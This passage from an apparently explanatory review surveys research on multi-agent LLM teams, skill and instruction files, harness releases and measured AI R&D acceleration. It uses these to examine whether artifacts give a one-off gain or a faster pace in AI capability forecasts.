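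The experiment shows that agents can preserve themes by rewriting them, but a name is much easier to preserve than a working procedure. Jones and Hauert had no comparison without decay, so they could not tell whether decay encouraged the rewriting. They also did not test larger groups or give the agents a task to get better at.

### From one agent to thirty

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave the same sets of questions to teams of 1 to 30 agents. The agents answered each question and then revised their answers twice. In some teams, agents saw each other's answers before revising, while in others each agent saw only its own.

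They measured variety as an effective team size. If a team's answers split evenly between two possibilities, its effective size is two, however many agents it has. The table gives values for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, calculated from their fitted curves.

| Agents | Maths, revising alone | Maths, debating | Multiple choice, debating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
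| 30 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Debate led the agents to agree but didn't make the team noticeably more accurate than when agents revised their answers alone. On the maths problems, accuracy rose from 10% to about 26% with debate and about 28% with solo revision. Bertalanič and Fortuna estimate that adding agents stops being worthwhile at about three to five agents on easier questions and about ten on harder ones.

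Variety is not always useful, though. Some of the extra variety in the maths answers came from agents making different mistakes, and copies of a strong model may agree because they are all right. The agents kept nothing from one question to the next, so these curves measure the value of extra attempts rather than the growth of a store of artifacts.

### When copies fail together

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues distinguish between choosing the best agent's answer and taking a majority vote. Suppose one coding agent can write a program that passes at most 70% of its tests, and another can reach at most 80%. A system that picks the better program can reach 80% but no more, because it can only return a program that one of them wrote. It may get there sooner, because it can take the larger improvement in each round. A computer check of the researchers' mathematics found a counterexample to their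 earlier guess that selection could exceed the best agent's limit.

This limit applies to one task at a time. Across many tasks, choosing the best answer to each can beat every individual agent if different agents solve different tasks. Sharing artifacts can also do more than selection, because an agent that reads another's script may be able to write more than it could alone.

Agents can choose an answer by majority vote without a verifier, but this works only if fewer than half of them fail each task. If three agents each fail a different one of three tasks, two are right on every task, so the vote gets all three tasks right. If all three agents fail the same task, the vote gets that task wrong too.

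In the coding experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, 30 runs of two Claude models tended to fail the same tasks. There were 23 tasks out of 55 that most of the runs failed, so a majority vote would have failed 42% of the tasks. A single run failed about 36% on average, though this difference could be due to chance. Every round had at least one task that all 30 runs failed. The runs used one company's models with similar prompts, so agents from different companies might fail the same tasks less often.

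### How many agents a thousand copies are worth

Suppose a firm averages its agents' estimates of how long a job will take. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of N estimates is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

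The effective number of agents never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between agents, however many the firm adds. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

Correlation between attempts does less damage when a verifier can pick the best one than when the attempts are averaged. If quality is normally distributed and the correlation is 0.5, averaging a thousand attempts is only about as reliable as averaging two independent ones, but the best of the thousand is as far above the mean as the best of about 56 independent attempts would be.

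The firm can also make its agents less alike. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that agents' outputs overlapped more as groups grew and less when the groups were more varied. When Bertalanič and Fortuna mixed three families of small models, the ceiling on effective team size during debate rose from about 1.8 to 2.9 on the maths problems and from 1.2 to 1.9 on one of the multiple-choice sets.

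Stengel-Eskin and colleagues suggest that a few innovators could be enough for a culture to accumulate, since some agents learned codes they could not have invented. They warn that a few strong agents could spread harmful ways of communicating through a larger, weaker group in the same way.

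## Deployed systems and forecasts

People and agents have built shared stores much larger than those in the experiments. Anthropic introduced the skill-file format in October 2025. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026, public repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, held at least 3.8 million skill files. Just over half were exact copies of other files, leaving about 1.9 million different texts. Li and colleagues collected files differently for SkillsBench and reached a similar figure of about two million.

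### Copying without much building

These counts show how fast the format spread, but they don't measure how much the files help. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports automatic checks on 138,133 different public skill files, 91.8% of which had at least one defect. Many defects were minor, such as a heading that only repeated the skill's name. A more serious defect, found in 52.3% of the files, was a description that left out when to use the skill.

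In a simple search test, the right skill ranked first for 88.5% of queries when its description passed the checks and 82.6% when it didn't. Poor descriptions therefore made skills somewhat harder to find, though agents choose skills differently from the search program. The checks mainly covered form, so a file could pass them all and still contain wrong advice.

In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to skills after someone copies them. They found 3,709 matches between skills in the public registry skills.sh and those in ordinary software projects. About 70% of the matched skills were almost identical in wording, and projects never modified 53% of the skills they reused. Projects rarely adopted later improvements from the registry, and their own changes mostly added local details.

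Projects copy skills faithfully, but improvements don't accumulate well, because an improvement made in one project seldom reaches the others that use the same skill. Gao and colleagues also found that projects were writing up similar knowledge separately, and they recommend that registries help combine it. Their sample covered only public projects, and a company with a well-kept private library might do better.

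### What revisions add

People do improve some of these files. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of 3,159 skills that had at least two versions, then tested whether rules added in real revisions changed what models did. One skill, for organizing notes, gained a rule to read an index of projects first. Across 16 models, none of 80 answers followed the rule with the old version, compared with 43 with the new one.

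Across all the added rules tested on these models, the new versions raised the share of answers that followed the rule by an average of 41 percentage points. The benefit was smaller when three agents carried out whole tasks, with the correctness of their results rising by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents that had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill kept only about half of the gain in taking the required action.

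This is good evidence that edits to deployed artifacts can improve a fixed model's work. But Wang and colleagues designed each request so that the new rule would matter, which makes the benefit larger than it would be in everyday use. They also compared only the first and last versions of each skill, typically two revisions apart, so we can't tell whether a tenth revision would help as much as the first.

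According to *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), most changes to skills on GitHub refine or complete the instructions, while verification and long-term feedback remain underdeveloped. Some registries have begun to require a test comparing performance with and without a skill before they list or sign it. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) warn that an author could resubmit a slightly edited skill until it passes. If a useless skill has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, an author who submits 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

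The same skill can also affect models very differently. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 public skills on 19 combinations of model and harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88 out of 100 for following the skills' instructions, while several other models scored 60 or less. The researchers work for Tessl, which runs the registry that supplied the skills, and they generated the tasks from the skills themselves. The scores are therefore better evidence of how well agents follow a skill than of whether the skill is worth following.

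### Instruction files for software projects

Many software projects also keep a general instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, for agents to read before they start work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, while files written by models lowered it by 2 points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was. The model-written files raised costs by 23%.

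The agents generally followed the instructions in their context files, and they explored and tested more as a result. Many developers also include overviews of the code, but these did not help. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found that the files had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. The agents failed because they designed features badly or connected them incorrectly, and knowing more about the project would not have fixed those errors.

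Khatri's results rule out only effects larger than about 10 to 15 points, so a modest benefit is still possible. Tests of whether code works may also miss the purpose of an instruction file, such as making an agent follow a company's naming rules. The revisions that Wang and colleagues studied helped mainly when they named a command or file location that the old skill hadn't mentioned. These studies suggest that an instruction file is most useful for supplying specific facts that an agent would otherwise miss.

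### Thirty-five releases of one harness

A harness is another artifact that people and agents keep improving, so comparing its successive releases directly tests whether capability accumulates. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, an open-source harness for coding agents, on the same 50 software problems with the same frozen model. The success rate did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens.

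Releases that added more features tended to score higher, but changes to how the harness communicated with the model or managed its context often came with lower scores. Every change to which the researchers traced a decline had passed the project's own automatic tests. Those tests checked whether the harness's code worked, not whether an agent using it solved more problems, so the project lacked the verifier it needed for a ratchet.

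This is one of the few long series from a deployed system with a fixed model, and it shows no buildup of capability on the measured tasks. But it covers only one harness, and 50 problems are too few to detect small gains reliably. Developers may also have focused on security or convenience, which a bug-fixing test wouldn't measure.

A better harness can still produce a large one-off gain. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of a harness on 169 software problems. With a context window of 20,480 tokens, the better configuration raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. With a much larger window, the two configurations had similar results on two of three benchmarks. Much of the gain probably came from coping with limited context, so it could disappear when a new model has a larger window.

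### Work sessions at one company

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues looked for diminishing returns in real programming at the software company where they work. They defined a session as a run of AI-assisted commits (saved sets of changes) less than four hours apart. This gave them 401 sessions in 23 repositories.

In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, later commits tended to change less code. In the fitted curve, each commit changed about 77% as many lines as the one before, so the fourth changed less than half as many as the first. Commits also tended to shrink in 9,395 sessions by programmers before AI tools, with each changing about 86% as many lines as the previous one. People often write most of a program first and then polish it, so the decline in the agent's sessions doesn't necessarily mean it was running out of improvements.

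The cause of the decline is therefore still unknown. Lines of code are also a poor measure of capability, since a ten-line correction can be more useful than a thousand new lines. The sessions were also too short to show whether a store of tools made the next month's work easier, even if work slowed within each day as usual.

### How today's models help build new weights

Artifacts can also affect AI progress indirectly. Engineers at an AI company use current models to write code and run experiments, and the results help them train the next model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's production software.

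Much of the evidence on this route comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarizes the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

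The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other companies. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning.

The estimate measures progress from one model to the next, and each new model has new weights, so even an accurate estimate isn't evidence that frozen models accumulate capability. The researchers' AI assistants also changed as newer models replaced older ones. The teams may have sped up because their assistants got better, because useful tools and notes had accumulated, or both, and the published figures don't separate these causes.

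A company could test whether artifacts keep adding capability by giving two groups of researchers the same AI assistant, with its weights fixed, for a year. One group would keep its growing store of tools and notes, while the other would regularly reset its store to the original version. If the first group's advantage kept widening, the artifacts would be contributing more than a one-off gain.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary of METR's assessment, reports that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

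Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much AI would have to help researchers to double overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she starts from the fact that better methods are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute. If the growth of training compute stays the same, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both research labor, L, and computing power for experiments, C. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

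√(L × C)

With C unchanged, doubling this rate takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because researchers find the easier improvements first. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up Anthropic staff informally reported, but both figures are rough. Her argument implies that AI's help must keep increasing just to maintain the doubled pace, unless computing power grows faster. Progress could therefore slow again even while the assistants keep improving.

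### Whether models need continual learning

Forecasters disagree about how much it matters that models don't learn from their work as people do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, that the lack of continual learning severely limits how useful models can be. He compared working with them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after a first mistake and giving the next student written instructions, a method that wouldn't teach anyone to play well.

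Patel's example is a handoff, and Liu's chains of agents partly support him, since they lost some of what a single agent had learned. The chains still kept more than half of it, but a game's rules are easier to write down than the feel of an instrument. Much office work is probably between the two in how easily it can be written down.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in an October 2025 interview that models lacked a culture of their own, meaning a growing body of knowledge that they write for each other. Anthropic introduced skill files that same month, and agents now help maintain them. In Wang and colleagues' sample, over a third of the commits that revised skills were signed by an AI agent or another automated program. Models therefore have more of a shared written record than when Karpathy spoke, although projects still make little use of each other's improvements.

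Others think long contexts and external memory may be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that broad training and learning within a long context could achieve much of what people expect from continual learning. *ContinualSkillBench* gives this view some support, since agents that could read their earlier work did better on later tasks without weight changes.

An agent that reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token context in ten days. After a year, it would depend on a memory system to select or summarize the right material. Froger and colleagues found that a larger context window lowered scores on long sequences of programming tasks, so a larger window isn't enough if the model uses the extra history badly.

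A company can also avoid the problem by training the lessons into its next model. Patel could therefore be right that frozen models learn poorly on the job even if AI as a whole advances quickly. His objection matters a great deal for forecasting what one unchanged model can do, but less for forecasting what the best available model will do if companies release new models often.

In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques such as better prompts, tools and harnesses. They estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain as each technique. Most of the techniques they measured matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Some of the techniques involved inexpensive fine-tuning, so not all of these gains apply to frozen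 models.

Later experiments, such as those with expert skill files on SkillsBench, have confirmed that a single improvement can bring a large gain. But further rounds may not add as much, judging by the 35 releases of Qwen Code.

### A head start or a faster pace

A forecaster should treat a one-off gain differently from a lasting change in the rate of progress. Suppose AI would reach some level of capability in five years at the current pace. If better artifacts provide a one-off gain worth six months of progress, it gets there in four and a half years. If they instead make progress 20% faster throughout, it takes 5 / 1.2 years, or about four years and two months.

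The date would be even earlier if the pace compounded. The last column of the table is based on a pace that starts at its current level and rises continuously by 20% a year.

| Time left at the current pace | One-off gain of six months | Pace 20% faster | Pace rising 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 10 months | 11 months |
| 3 years | 2 years 6 months | 2 years 6 months | 2 years 5 months |
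| 5 years | 4 years 6 months | 4 years 2 months | 3 years 7 months |
| 10 years | 9 years 6 months | 8 years 4 months | 5 years 8 months |

For a goal one year away, the one-off gain saves the most time. For a goal three years away, it saves as much time as a 20% faster pace, and for more distant goals the faster pace saves more. Mistaking a one-off gain for compounding therefore distorts long-range forecasts the most.

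The figures of Davidson and colleagues must be converted into years of compute growth before they can be used in such a calculation. If training compute were growing fivefold a year and nothing else changed, an improvement equivalent to five times the compute would be worth one year, and one equivalent to twenty times would be worth about 22 months (ln 20 / ln 5 ≈ 1.86 years). Even gains this large would provide only a one-time head start unless similar ones followed.

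A gain must also last until the date in question. If the next model makes half of a six-month advantage unnecessary, only three months remain. Faster improvement in artifacts speeds up only the part of progress that comes from artifacts. If that part is a quarter of the total and becomes 20% faster, overall progress speeds up by 5%, which shortens a five-year forecast to about four years and nine months.

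Forecasters can also count the same gain twice. Past benchmark scores often come from agents with tools and increasingly good harnesses, so a trend line through those scores already includes some gains from artifacts. A forecaster should change the forecast date only for improvements beyond those in the trend.

The speed-up at Anthropic belongs in a forecast about successive models. If the pace there doubled and stayed doubled, five years of progress at the old rate would take two and a half years. At 1.4 times the old pace, it would take about three years and seven months. These figures already include any contribution from the researchers' accumulated tools and notes, so adding it separately would count it twice.

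The estimate also surprised some people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. At those rates, five years of progress would take about 3.8 to 4.3 years, compared with 2.5 years at METR's central estimate. Because estimates of the current pace differ so much, forecasters should use a range of rates and revise it as new measurements arrive.
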